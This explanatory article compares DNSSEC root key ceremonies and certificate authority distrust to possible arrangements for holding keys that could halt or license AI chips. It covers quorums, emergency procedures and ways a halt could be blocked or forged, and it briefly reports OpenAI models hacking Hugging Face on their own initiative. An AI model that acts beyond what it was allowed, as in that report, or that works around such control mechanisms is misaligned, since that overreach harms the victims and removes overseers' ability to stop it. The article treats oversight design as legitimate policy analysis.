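# DNSSEC root key ceremonies and certificate authority distrust as models for custody of AI chip halt keys

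## What is an AI chip halt key, and why look to the internet for ways to guard one?

An AI chip halt key is a private signing key, a long secret number, that its holder could use or withhold to make AI chips stop. AI chips are specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run large AI models. Researchers have proposed chips that run only while they hold a signed permission, or that shut down when they receive a signed order, so that governments could halt dangerous AI work quickly and in many places at once. As of December 2026, no AI chip on sale is publicly known to respond to such a key. Most of the writing so far is about the chip and what would make it stop, with much less about who would keep the key, in what building, and how many people would have to agree before anyone could use it.

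If chips in many countries obey the same key, whoever controls it can stop computers in all of those countries. They might do so by mistake or under pressure from a government, and a thief who copied the key could do it too. Failing to stop chips when necessary is also serious. The halt authority, meaning the person or body entitled to decide that AI chips must stop, may order a halt and find that the people with the key are unwilling, unreachable or under arrest. People could also lose the key through a dead device or a forgotten password, leaving chips that nobody can stop or, in some designs, that nobody can restart. Protecting against one of these problems can make another worse. Spare copies protect against loss but give thieves more to steal, and requiring many people to take part makes a wrongful halt harder but also slows a rightful one.

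### Signatures, private keys and the machines that hold them

A digital signature is a number attached to a message that lets anyone check who approved the message and whether someone has altered it since. The signer first generates a pair of keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone can have. To sign, the signer's software computes a short fingerprint of the message (a hash) and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then run a test on the message and signature, which succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly that message. This assumes that nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A successful test proves that somebody used the private key, but not that the right people wanted it used. Signatures also don't expire on their own, so an attacker can replay an old message unless it carries an expiry date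 or a fresh random number.

A private key in an ordinary computer file is only as safe as the computer. Banks and other organisations with valuable keys therefore use a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores a private key and signs messages with it without revealing it. If someone drills into the case of a good HSM, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the key. Many HSMs can also enforce a quorum, written k of n. The owner gives smart cards to n people, the keyholders, and the device will not sign until k of them have presented their cards. This prevents k − 1 conspiring keyholders from signing, and lets the owner lose n − k cards and still sign. In a 3 of 5 quorum, k − 1 and n − k are both two. An HSM does not protect against bad judgement, because it will sign whatever a quorum of keyholders submits.

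### Names and certificates on the internet

The domain name system (DNS) is the internet's directory. When someone types a name such as example.org, a program on the network called a resolver looks up the numerical address that computers need. It starts from the root zone, a fairly small file that lists the servers for every top-level domain, such as .org or .de. The .org servers direct it to the servers for example.org, which supply the address. The engineers who designed DNS in the 1980s gave it no way to check answers, so an attacker whose false reply arrives first can send users to the wrong machine.

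DNSSEC, the DNS Security Extensions, adds the missing check by having the operator of each zone sign its records. The zone above publishes a signed fingerprint of the operator's public key, so a resolver can check example.org's key against .org's signature, and .org's key against the root's. No zone is above the root, so the resolver has to accept the root's public key without further proof, which makes that key a trust anchor. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, keeps the matching private key, called the root zone's Key Signing Key, or root key. Resolvers that check signatures reject any answer whose signature fails, so a serious error with the root key could make names stop working for everyone who depends on those resolvers.

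Browsers have a similar problem with websites. When a browser connects to a bank, it receives a public key and must verify whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website until a given date. The signer is a certificate authority (CA), a company or public body that first checks whether the applicant controls the site's name. The browser accepts the certificate if the chain of signatures ends at a CA in its root store, the list of CAs that a browser or operating system trusts. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, keep the most influential lists. In general, any CA on a list can sign a certificate for any website, so a break-in at the least careful CA endangers everybody. Individual errors can be handled by revocation, which cancels a single certificate before it expires. If a CA proves wholly unreliable, a browser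 maker can distrust it, which means it stops accepting certificates from the whole organisation.

### Deciding, holding and obeying

Discussions of an "AI kill switch" tend to combine three jobs that could belong to different people. The first is deciding that chips must stop. The second is custody, which means holding the key and producing the signature. The third is enforcement, in which something in the chip checks the signature and acts on it, even if the chip's owner objects. These jobs require very different skills. A council of ministers may have every right to order a halt but not know how to keep a key secure. Enforcement is mostly a matter of resisting tampering by whoever has physical access to the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper resistance as an open challenge, with attackers that might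 include states.

An authority that holds a signing key can halt a chip in two ways. It can issue a stop order, which is a signed command to stop. It can also decline to renew the chip's operating licence, a signed permission that the chip needs in order to run and that covers only a limited time or amount of computation.

Keeping custody of the key separate from the decision takes deliberate work, as a recent design shows. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose that the people an AI agent affects should decide, for each period, whether it may keep running. They contribute units of a special currency for or against, and the formula favours breadth of support over wealth. For example, five supporters who give 4 units each count for 100, while one objector who gives 36 counts for 36. If the supporters win by enough, and the agent is within separately certified safety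 limits, the chip receives a signed licence that names the model, a compute budget and a time window. The chip halts when the budget or the time runs out. Chandra and colleagues concede that whoever holds the licence signing key "is the governance authority". They are right, because the chip checks only the signature and the keyholder can therefore ignore the vote. They suggest that a group of representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent might hold the key, but do not develop the suggestion.

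Some halts need no key. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce international AI agreements, points out that once every AI chip sits in a monitored facility, the operator can cut the power to a whole building from a single point. The study treats this as the reliable last resort. It works for a party that controls the building, or has inspectors inside it and a cooperative government outside. A halt key matters most where those conditions fail, which is also where the people whose chips it could halt will be most suspicious of it.

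### What exists in December 2026

The fullest engineering survey is Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026). It sorts 20 mechanisms from the policy literature into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, a nine-step measure of how close an invention is to being ready for use. Some mechanisms get more than one rating because they have easier and harder versions.

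| Rating | Readiness level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or products exist | Export controls; inspections of data centres |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but without working prototypes | Off-switches in the chip; remote disablement, as engineering |
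| Speculative | 1 | A concept without a clear path to a product | Remote disablement, as politics; training runs that need several parties' signatures |

Remote disablement has a split rating because Ansari thinks the main objection to it is political, in that many states would refuse to let someone abroad turn off their machines. Sharing the power among several independent jurisdictions might soften the objection, but according to Ansari such arrangements "have been proposed conceptually but not designed in detail". For training runs that start only after several parties have signed, the entry reports no prototype. It lists several open questions, almost none of which concern the chip hardware: how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory fails to respond, who selects the signatories, and how much delay the signing would add.

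These ratings come from a review of published work, so they do not cover unpublished projects inside chip companies. They also draw partly on an earlier assessment in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. That paper gave on-chip restriction its lowest grade, reserved for technology that "lacks even functional prototypes", and gave controls at the data centre level its highest.

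Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has keys fused into it at manufacture and checks the signature on its firmware when it starts. The industry is therefore familiar with the idea of a chip that relies on a signing key held elsewhere. But the H100 lacks protection against an owner who attacks the chip physically, because Nvidia designed it for cloud customers. Ansari cites an estimate that governance mechanisms of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

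Much of this follows two American proposals from 2024. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would not run without a valid "operating license", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The research organisation RAND described a scheme in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its performance.

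Newer designs have improved enforcement. In July, Ma and Forzani (2026) argued in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that full shutdown is too blunt, because it also stops harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. They propose restricting the chip's access to fast memory instead. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, cutting a single memory resource to an eighth of normal, or raising a delay eightfold, reduced the speed of the most sensitive AI workload they tested by about 80%. The added circuitry was negligible. The chip accepts commands only after verifying the signature of a "trusted authority", but Ma and Forzani leave others to decide who that authority is. In August, Chandra and colleagues identified this custody problem but did not solve it, so neither design changes Ansari's finding.

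Treaty drafts have the same gap. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches and three include offline licensing. One includes both, so six of the eight rely on at least one of these measures. The table covers only technical measures, and the study sets institutional structure aside. One of the eight, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is fairly definite about who makes decisions. It assigns them to an executive council that begins with the United States and China. Enforcement relies at first on inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips, while the member states develop tamper-resistant mechanisms to put inside the chips.

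Legislators, meanwhile, have concentrated on rules for finding chips, which would not give anyone a key to stop them. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", according to the March 2026 committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that inspections, company attestations or location signals could all satisfy this requirement, and counts the act among three chip bills under consideration for the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was outstanding, had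 agreed the day before to attach three chip-export bills to that package.

Another American bill does deal with stopping AI models. Members of both parties introduced it in July 2026, after OpenAI models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reported that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or shutdown of models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The order would go to the people who run the model, and the fine would make them comply. The bill would therefore create an authority to halt models but no halt key, and that authority would presumably reach only companies that American courts can compel.

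AI companies have their own ways to stop an AI system. For example, Axios reports that an automated monitor at OpenAI alerts staff to dangerous behaviour by an agent, and staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This kind of safeguard works on a company's own systems and depends on the company's willingness to use it.

### Why these two precedents

Custody, then, is the job that has received the least work. The internet offers a closer model for it than either nuclear launch procedures or the International Atomic Energy Agency. People in nearly every country depend on private keys held by organisations that most of them never chose, and these arrangements have a long public record that includes their failures. Ansari compares multiparty signing to the two-person rule for a nuclear launch, but launch procedures belong to a single state's armed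 forces, which keep the details secret. The International Atomic Energy Agency works across borders, but only by consent, and Ansari observes that it cannot switch off a reactor from a distance.

Custody of the DNS root key is spread among people inside and outside ICANN. ICANN keeps the key in hardware security modules (HSMs) and uses it only at key ceremonies, which are scripted, recorded and witnessed. Volunteers from many countries who are not ICANN staff take part. They have no say over what goes into the root zone, so the arrangement also separates holding the key from deciding what it is used for. It is a weaker model for a halt key because everyone involved wants the root key to work, while some halt keyholders' governments might badly want the halt key to fail when it is needed.

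Spreading custody also does little good when the whole organisation around the key has become careless or corrupt. The history of certificate authorities (CAs) is more useful for that problem. Browser makers withdrew trust from DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, in 2011 after an intruder had used its systems to issue false certificates, and from Symantec, one of the largest CAs, in 2017–2018. They didn't have to seize a private key in either case, because they could change their own software to reject the CA's signatures. That remedy needs somebody outside the failed organisation who can change what the devices accept. A handful of browser makers can do this with an ordinary update, but some off-switch designs fix the public key permanently in the chip's read-only memory.

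## How is the DNS root key kept, and what do the international keyholders control?

ICANN keeps the hardware security modules (HSMs) that hold the root key at two guarded sites in the United States, one in El Segundo, California, and one in Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, ICANN staff and a few volunteers meet at one of the sites, take an HSM out of a safe, and use it to sign the public keys that the root zone will use in the coming quarter. The volunteers, called Trusted Community Representatives, cannot work for ICANN or for Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone file. In normal operation, the staff need at least three of these volunteers present to use the root key.

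The main rules are in IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), now in its eighth edition. IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, is the name for ICANN's work on the internet's central registries. An ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers does this work with ICANN's staff and buildings.

### What the root key signs

The root zone uses two signing keys. Verisign holds the zone-signing key, which signs the zone's records, including the fingerprints of the keys for .org, .de and other top-level domains. The other, the root key, signs only a short list of public keys, which includes Verisign's. To check the record for .org, a resolver first uses the root's public key, which it already trusts, to check the list. It then uses Verisign's public key from the list to check the record.

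This division lets ICANN keep the root key offline. Verisign's systems sign the root zone every day, which would be impractical if people had to fly in from several countries each time the key was used. The list of keys changes much less often, mainly when Verisign replaces its own key each quarter. IANA also bars anyone with a role in access to the root key from having a role in access to Verisign's key.

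### An ordinary ceremony

Verisign begins preparing a month or two before a ceremony by generating a Key Signing Request. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), this file contains the public keys that need signatures for the next calendar quarter. Verisign sends it to IANA over an encrypted connection. An intruder in either organization's systems could swap in a different file, so IANA staff confirm the file's hash with Verisign by another route, such as a telephone call, before using it. Verisign also signs each set of keys in the request, which proves that it has the matching private key.

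Participants arrive about an hour and a half early to pass security, and staff escort them to the ceremony room. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremony scheduling* allows three hours for a routine ceremony and reserves the following day in case something goes wrong. The most recent ceremony, documented in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63*, started at 1 p.m. on 12 November 2026 in Culpeper.

The ceremony room is behind several layers of doors, and the safe room is a further layer inside it. Each layer has its own access control, with cameras and an automatic log. A staff member called the Ceremony Administrator performs most of the steps in a written script. Another, the Internal Witness, checks that the administrator follows it and records any departure. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) bars the administrator from entering the ceremony room or the safe room without an internal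 witness. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* explains that a second administrator and witness stay with the guests while the first pair is in the safe room.

The safe room contains two safes. One holds the HSMs and their supporting equipment, and the other holds safe deposit boxes. A different staff member, called a Safe Security Controller, opens each safe. IANA appoints two controllers for each safe so that a ceremony can go ahead if one is ill, but no controller can open both safes.

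The volunteers who attend ceremonies are called Crypto Officers, and there are seven for each site. Each officer has a deposit box with two locks, and both keys are needed to open it. Staff keep one key, and the officer brings the other from home. The box holds a smart card in a numbered, tamper-evident bag. At least three officers must be present before anyone opens a box.

Back in the ceremony room, the staff start a computer that has no network connection and set its clock by hand. They connect an HSM and insert the officers' smart cards one at a time. Once three of the site's seven cards have been inserted, the HSM makes the root key available for signing. IANA's newer HSMs take small USB tokens instead of smart cards, but the quorum is the same.

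The smart cards add less security than one might expect, because their PIN is public. IANA's published *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 for every card, so a thief with three cards and access to the module would already know it. The building, the safes, the deposit boxes and the requirement that several people be in the room protect the root key from such a thief.

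The staff bring Verisign's signing request to the computer on removable media, such as a USB stick. The software checks Verisign's signatures and the details of each key set, and then the HSM signs. Signing takes up a small part of the ceremony. November's ceremony started at 18:00 UTC, and the names of its four signing logs contain times between 19:25 and 19:39. Most of the remaining time is spent fetching, checking and returning equipment. There were four logs because ICANN was in the middle of replacing the root key, and the staff prepared signatures for going ahead with the replacement, waiting or backing out.

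A quorum of officers must stay in the room while the module is active. Switching the key off can also take three cards, and IANA prefers to use ones that did not switch it on, which tests more of them. Staff seal the cards and the module in tamper-evident bags and return them to the safes. The officers take their box keys home, and IANA sends the signatures to Verisign.

Seven further volunteers, the Recovery Key Share Holders, have no part in this routine. Their role is to help restore the root key if ICANN's modules fail. Staff keep encrypted backups at both sites, and each holder keeps a card with one share of the key that decrypts the backups. The holders store their cards in places of their own choosing, far from each other, and any five of the seven can reconstruct the decryption key. Backups of the newer modules use what IANA calls a domain key. Under the current Practice Statement,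 either five of the seven recovery holders or five of seven Crypto Officers can reconstruct it.

| Role | Drawn from | What the person controls | How many must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony Administrator | Staff | Entry to the safe room, with a witness; most steps of the script | 1 |
| Internal Witness | Staff | Entry to the safe room, with the administrator; the record of departures from the script | 1 |
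| Safe Security Controller | Staff | One of the two safes | 1 of 2 for each safe |
| Crypto Officer | Volunteers | The key to one deposit box | 3 of 7 at each site |
| Recovery Key Share Holder | Volunteers | One share of the key that decrypts the backups | 5 of 7, in a recovery only |

### How long the signatures last

A ceremony produces signatures for one calendar quarter. IANA divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days and signs a separate list of keys for each slot. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so it overlaps the next by about 11 days. Verisign publishes the lists in turn, without using the root key again. It could therefore continue even if ICANN's sites were out of action, but ICANN also cannot stop the lists for the rest of the quarter by refusing to sign.

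Short signature validity limits the damage from an old list. If someone stole Verisign's zone-signing key and ICANN signed a new list without it, an attacker could replay the old list to a resolver, but only until its signature expired. Verisign must also keep the unused signatures confidential, because an attacker could use them to keep a stolen key useful for longer.

IANA must hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter it covers. The November ceremony took place 50 days before the next quarter, which begins on 1 January 2027. If it had failed, Verisign would still have had signatures for the rest of 2026. Under IANA's schedule, the last of these would be valid from about 20 December to about 10 January, so ICANN would have had roughly eight weeks to try again.

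If nobody made new signatures in that time, resolvers that check DNSSEC would no longer have a valid list of root keys. They could not verify anything in the root zone, and would return an error instead of an address. Websites and email would stop working for their users, even on domains whose owners had never adopted DNSSEC, because every lookup depends on the root. The servers behind those names would still be running, and people whose resolvers do not check signatures would notice little. Resolver operators could restore service by turning the checks off, but they would lose the protection the checks provide.

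The root key resembles a key that signs operating licences more than one that signs stop orders, because DNSSEC validation keeps working only if enough people continue to meet and sign. But resolver operators choose to check signatures and can stop doing so, whereas a halt mechanism is useful only if the chip's owner cannot switch it off.

### Who the volunteers are

ICANN's staff choose the representatives. Anyone can submit a statement of interest, and staff review the statements when there is a vacancy. There are no elections or government nominations, and ICANN does not disclose its discussions of candidates. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* asks for people with good judgement who understand the domain name system and speak English, and who together represent as wide a range of places and cultures as possible. It excludes anyone from an organisation affiliated with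 the management of the root zone. Successful candidates pass a background check, repeated every five years, that covers their employment, references, education and, as far as national law allows, finances.

The keyholders are unpaid, though ICANN offers airfare, accommodation and a stipend for incidental costs. A Crypto Officer travels to one or two ceremonies a year and can lose the position for attending none. Officers also promise to be available for an emergency ceremony on two or three days' notice. Because both sites are in the United States, IANA asks them in *Trusted Community Representative Roles* to keep a valid passport and, where necessary, an American visa. Recovery holders show once a year that they still have their card in its sealed bag, and every five years they bring it to a ceremony so that staff can test or update it.

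IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* listed 21 active representatives from 17 countries in late 2026. The officers for Culpeper are from Australia, Chile, the Czech Republic, Sri Lanka, Sweden, the United States and Zimbabwe. Those for El Segundo are from Brazil, Germany, Iceland, Mauritius, the Philippines, Sweden and Tanzania. The recovery holders are two Americans and one each from China, the Czech Republic, Denmark, New Zealand, and Trinidad and Tobago. Nobody on the list is from Russia, although Dmitry Burkov was an officer for El Segundo from 2010 to 2023.

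Twelve backup representatives can fill vacancies. Five are American and three are from the Netherlands, which makes them less varied in nationality than the active group, so future appointments could make the keyholders less international unless ICANN recruits more widely.

On 18 November 2025 ICANN announced eight new representatives. NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025) lists them as Lodrina Cherne, Tim April, Alison Wood and Ryan Hurst from the United States, Nabil Benamar from Morocco, Kenny Huang from Taiwan, Matt Pounsett from Canada and Nathalie Trenaman from the Netherlands. Only Cherne, a Crypto Officer for Culpeper, has an active role. The other seven are backups and have no box key or recovery card.

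Keyholders turn over slowly. ICANN can require an officer to retire after five years, but it retires at most one long-serving officer at each ceremony so that experienced people remain. Subramanian Moonesamy of Mauritius has been an officer since the first ceremonies in 2010. Recovery holders have no term limit, and three of the present seven have also served since 2010. But long service gives anyone who wants to bribe or threaten a keyholder many years to do it, and ICANN publishes the keyholders' names and countries.

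### Witnesses, records and audits

IANA publishes the script for each ceremony in advance and broadcasts the event live for anyone to watch. A few members of the public or the press can attend in person if they arrange it beforehand, and a representative of Verisign and an outside auditor also attend. Afterwards, IANA posts the script with the staff's annotations, the footage from three audit cameras, and the logs from the computer and the HSM. It also posts a copy of the computer's operating system with its hash, so that an outside expert can inspect the software.

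The volunteers are also part of this audience. They can raise concerns during the ceremony, and IANA expects them to report back to the technical community on how the staff behaved. IANA's *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives* describes them as "ambassadors" and says the system should be easier to trust if respected people take part. That is a reasonable hope, but it puts them in an awkward position, because ICANN wants them to promote confidence in the system and also to criticise it when necessary, and ICANN decides whether they keep the role.

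Small departures from the script are normal. If something unexpected happens, such as a broken lock or an error in the script, the staff consult the people in the room, agree on a plan and record what they did in the annotated version.

ICANN pays an accounting firm to audit the operation every year. The firm must be independent of ICANN and Verisign, and its staff may not hold any of the keys or cards. It produces a SOC 3 report, in which auditors publish their opinion on whether an organisation's controls work. If the auditors find a serious problem, they can embarrass ICANN and advise its management, but they cannot order changes. Management decides what to do, and has 30 days to produce a plan if there is an immediate threat to the root key.

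Public video is good evidence that a ceremony followed its script, but much weaker evidence that nobody used the root key at some other time. For that, outsiders have to rely on door records, safe logs and the numbers on the sealed bags, which auditors check. Under IANA's key management policy, "undetected theft, tampering, or unauthorized use" of the root key is "completely unacceptable". Many of the system's precautions reflect this concern with detection, because they would leave clear traces of an abuse even where they could not physically prevent it.

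### What the volunteers can refuse, and what they cannot

A Crypto Officer's key opens one lock on one box in a building that ICANN controls. BTW Media's *Gaurab Raj Upadhaya and the bounded custody of the root key*, a profile of the Nepalese officer for Culpeper from 2010 to 2023, notes that the role never gave him possession of the root key or the ability to sign anything alone. The root key leaves an HSM only in encrypted form, for backup, and officers do not take their cards home. Recovery holders do keep their cards, but the encrypted backups are in ICANN's safes, so all seven holders together would have nothing to decrypt without ICANN's staff.

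The officers can block a ceremony by refusing to attend, but five of a site's seven would have to stay away to prevent a quorum. ICANN could then use the other site, so blocking both would take ten of the 14 officers. Even that would not stop ICANN permanently. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) covers emergencies in which officers cannot attend. If there is time, they send their box keys by courier, as some did in 2020. If the keys are unavailable, staff drill the boxes open, film themselves doing it and write formal statements of what happened. The staff then carry out the signing, and hold another ceremony to issue new box keys once enough officers can travel.

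IANA wrote these instructions for disasters, and using them to defeat a protest would be a flagrant abuse. But they show that ICANN's staff could physically sign without the volunteers, since a handful of staff acting together could reach the HSM and drill open the boxes. The staff could not easily keep this secret, or persuade the technical community afterwards that the signatures deserved its trust.

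ICANN also writes the rules, through a committee of people from ICANN and its affiliate that manages the Practice Statement and can amend it. The committee must publish its changes and invites suggestions from the public, but the volunteers have no vote. If ICANN wanted a quorum of two, or no outside officers at all, the officers could object and resign but could not formally block the change.

Crypto Officers have even less influence over the contents of the root zone. To change its entry, the operator of a top-level domain applies to IANA. IANA staff check the request, then Verisign makes the change and signs it with the zone-signing key, without involving any Crypto Officer. Officers could not protect a country's domain from deletion by withholding their cards, because Verisign would already have the signatures for that quarter. If they refused to help with the next quarter's signatures,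 they would put every other country's domain at risk along with the one they wanted to protect. An officer also could not remove a particular domain that their government disliked.

If a halt key followed this model, its keyholders would confirm that the staff had followed the procedure and signed the right file, but would not judge whether the decision behind the file was wise. That suits the root zone, where few people want keyholders to judge decisions about domains such as .org. It is much less clear that it would suit a key that stops computers in other countries.

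### Do seven people control the internet?

Activating an HSM takes at least seven people: an administrator, an internal witness, two safe controllers and three Crypto Officers. The long-running story that seven people control the internet is closest to the truth if it refers to this group, but four of them are ICANN staff, and the individuals change from one ceremony to the next. The number also matches the seven Crypto Officers at each site and the seven Recovery Key Share Holders.

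IANA designed the combination of roles so that, if 5% of the people in trusted roles were dishonest, the chance of a dishonest group being able to reach the root key would be below one in a million. The calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others'. This is reasonable for private greed, but not when several people face pressure from the same source, such as a shared employer or the government of the country they are in.

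If seven such people did conspire, they could sign a false list of keys containing one of their own, and use that key to sign a forged root zone. Resolvers would accept the forgery if they received it, but they normally fetch the root zone's records from servers run by 12 separate organisations, which get the genuine version from Verisign. The conspirators would also have to intercept a victim's traffic or break into the servers. They could then send selected people to false addresses. That would be serious, but they still could not read everyone's email or shut down the network, because the domain name system only supplies addresses and the traffic travels separately.

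The keyholders could do wider damage by inaction, if nobody signed for two months and ICANN's emergency measures also failed. Day to day, the ICANN and Verisign staff who process changes to the root zone have more influence over which names work than all 21 keyholders combined.

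## What happened when a ceremony was disrupted or the root key had to be replaced?

In 2020, a broken lock seriously disrupted one key ceremony and the COVID-19 pandemic seriously disrupted another. ICANN completed both in time, so resolvers never ran out of valid signatures. It has replaced the root key twice, in October 2018 and October 2026. Each replacement took years to prepare and seems to have caused little disruption. ICANN has never had to replace the root key in a hurry.

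### The safe that would not open

ICANN had scheduled its 40th ceremony for 12 February 2020 in El Segundo, to sign keys for April to June. The day before, staff were fitting a newer lock to one of the safes when they found that they could not open the safe. *Root KSK Management in 2020*, a presentation by the head of IANA (Davies, 2020), reports that the lock indicated the combination was correct, but the bolt did not move. Staff had to consider whether a colleague had misdialled, because the mechanism is awkward and imposes growing delays after wrong attempts.

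They decided to drill the safe, which took a locksmith about 20 hours over two days, partly because the drilling set off its anti-burglary features. The volunteers had flights home to catch, so ICANN risked losing its quorum before the safe was open. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) mentioned that the ceremony could move to the replica site in Culpeper, but the deposit boxes there belong to a different set of Crypto Officers. The ceremony took place in El Segundo four days late, but still more than six weeks before anyone needed the new signatures.

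An anti-theft device had locked the staff out, but the root key and the HSMs were fine. The schedule allowed enough spare time that the delay was only an inconvenience. According to Davies, staff had solved every problem in the previous ten years on the day of the ceremony, without needing the reserve day.

### A ceremony without the volunteers

The next ceremony was due on 23 April 2020 in Culpeper. By then, travel restrictions made it hard to bring people together from several countries. ICANN had spread the roles around the world to make collusion difficult, and Davies called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy when recovering from this kind of threat". Without a ceremony, DNSSEC checks would start failing in July.

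ICANN (2020) set out four options in the minutes of a special board meeting on 16 April, in order of preference:

| Option | Arrangement | Main weakness | When to move to the next option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hold the ceremony as planned, with at least three officers | Depends on international travel | When the head of IANA loses confidence in the plan |
| B | Use only people based in the United States | Only three of Culpeper's officers live there, so all three must attend | If impossible by 8 May |
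| C | Use only staff from the Los Angeles area, in El Segundo | No volunteers in the room | If impossible by 19 June |
| D | Stop signing the root zone | Resolver operators everywhere must turn off their checks at short notice, with a high risk of outages | Last resort, for the board to decide |

ICANN chose option C. Four officers, one more than the quorum of three, each sent their box key to a different staff member in the Los Angeles area. Seven staff of ICANN or its affiliate carried out the ceremony on site. The officers joined a private video call in which they could interrupt with questions or objections, and the public could watch the usual broadcast.

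Some operators disliked the plan. When Davies described it on a mailing list in March, including the possibility of drilling the boxes open, Myasoedov (2020) replied that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the system. He had a point, because the staff could then sign without the volunteers. But ICANN had consulted the volunteers about the plan, they had agreed to send their keys, and outsiders could see both facts. Their consent probably did more for public confidence than the locks, since ICANN had drilled open the boxes of two volunteers who resigned in earlier years.

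ICANN also had to change its rules to allow the new options, and an internal committee amended the DNSSEC Practice Statement on 6 April, less than three weeks before the ceremony. This was reasonable because everyone involved wanted the signatures made. Governments that distrust each other would find a similar rule much harder to accept for a halt key, because each would especially want its own keyholder in the room during an emergency.

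More sites would not necessarily have helped. Extra copies of a key protect against a local disaster, but someone has to reach all of them when the key must be destroyed. GlobalSign, a certificate authority, kept active copies of its root keys on three continents so that it could survive losing access to one or two of them. The pandemic affected all three at once, as TechTarget's *COVID-19 strains critical certificate authority processes* reported. GlobalSign then discovered a compliance problem that required it to destroy some keys, so its staff had to visit every site with an active copy during the lockdowns. For the European site, its security chief drove a colleague across several countries in an 18-hour day, through police stops and border checks.

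### Nine months of signatures at once

The April 2020 ceremony produced signatures for nine months instead of three, enough to last until the end of March 2021. ICANN again signed for nine months on 11 February 2021, at a ceremony planned for seven local staff (Pavez, 2020, *KSK Ceremony 42 Date and Plan*). The next ceremony in IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, a list of all ceremonies since 2010, was on 14 October 2021, so two ceremonies had produced the signatures that normally take six.

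Signing ahead meant ICANN did not have to assemble anyone for nearly ten months after April 2020, and it could have used that time to redesign the system if the pandemic had worsened. The board minutes list this as one of the reasons for the decision.

Signing keys nine months ahead lengthened the period in which a theft could do damage, because Verisign had to generate the keys earlier and guard them for longer before using them. Olaf Kolkman, a Crypto Officer, told TechTarget that quarterly signing limits the exposure to about 90 days if someone steals one of Verisign's zone-signing keys. A thief would need both a future key and the matching signatures to forge root zone records.

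ICANN reduced this risk by holding the extra signatures itself and sending them to Verisign one quarter at a time. After the February 2021 ceremony, for example, it sent the first set on 17 February and the second on 17 May (Pavez, 2021, *SKR 2021-Q4 has been Transmitted to the RZ Maintainer*). But ICANN then had to protect the stored signatures as well as the root key, and the quorum of officers had no part in releasing them.

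If keyholders signed nine months of operating licences for AI chips in advance, they could no longer halt the chips by refusing to sign until the stock had run out. The power to halt the chips would have passed to whoever stored the licences and decided when to release them.

### How a rollover works

A rollover is the planned replacement of one trust anchor by another. Even a key that nobody has stolen is worth replacing, because attackers have longer to break a key that stays in use and operators who never replace keys get no practice. According to *Rolling the root key* (2026) by APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, the root key is harder to replace than others because no higher zone can authenticate a new one. Each resolver that checks signatures has to obtain the new key separately.

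Most do so automatically, by a method from StJohns (2007), in *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors*, an internet standard usually called RFC 5011. A root key rollover that uses it has five steps:

1. ICANN's staff generate a new key in an HSM at one site, and copy it to the other site at a later ceremony.
2. IANA adds the new public key to the root's list of keys. The old key still signs the list, so resolvers can check that the addition is genuine.
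3. A resolver that sees the new key starts a timer, normally of 30 days. If it receives a validly signed list without the new key during that time, it abandons the count. Once the time is up and it has seen the new key in one more valid list, it accepts the key as a trust anchor alongside the old one.
4. On a date announced in advance, the new key takes over the signing of the list.
5. Some months later, IANA publishes the old key with a mark that means "revoked", in a list signed by both keys. Resolvers stop trusting the old key immediately and permanently. IANA later removes it from the list, and the staff delete the private key.

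The 30-day wait protects against a thief who has copied the old key and uses it to sign a list containing a key of their own. Resolvers would otherwise trust the thief's key at once. Because any genuine list would stop the count, the thief must keep every genuine list from reaching a resolver for the full 30 days. This is difficult to do to many resolvers, though StJohns acknowledges that a determined attacker could do it to one by intercepting its traffic.

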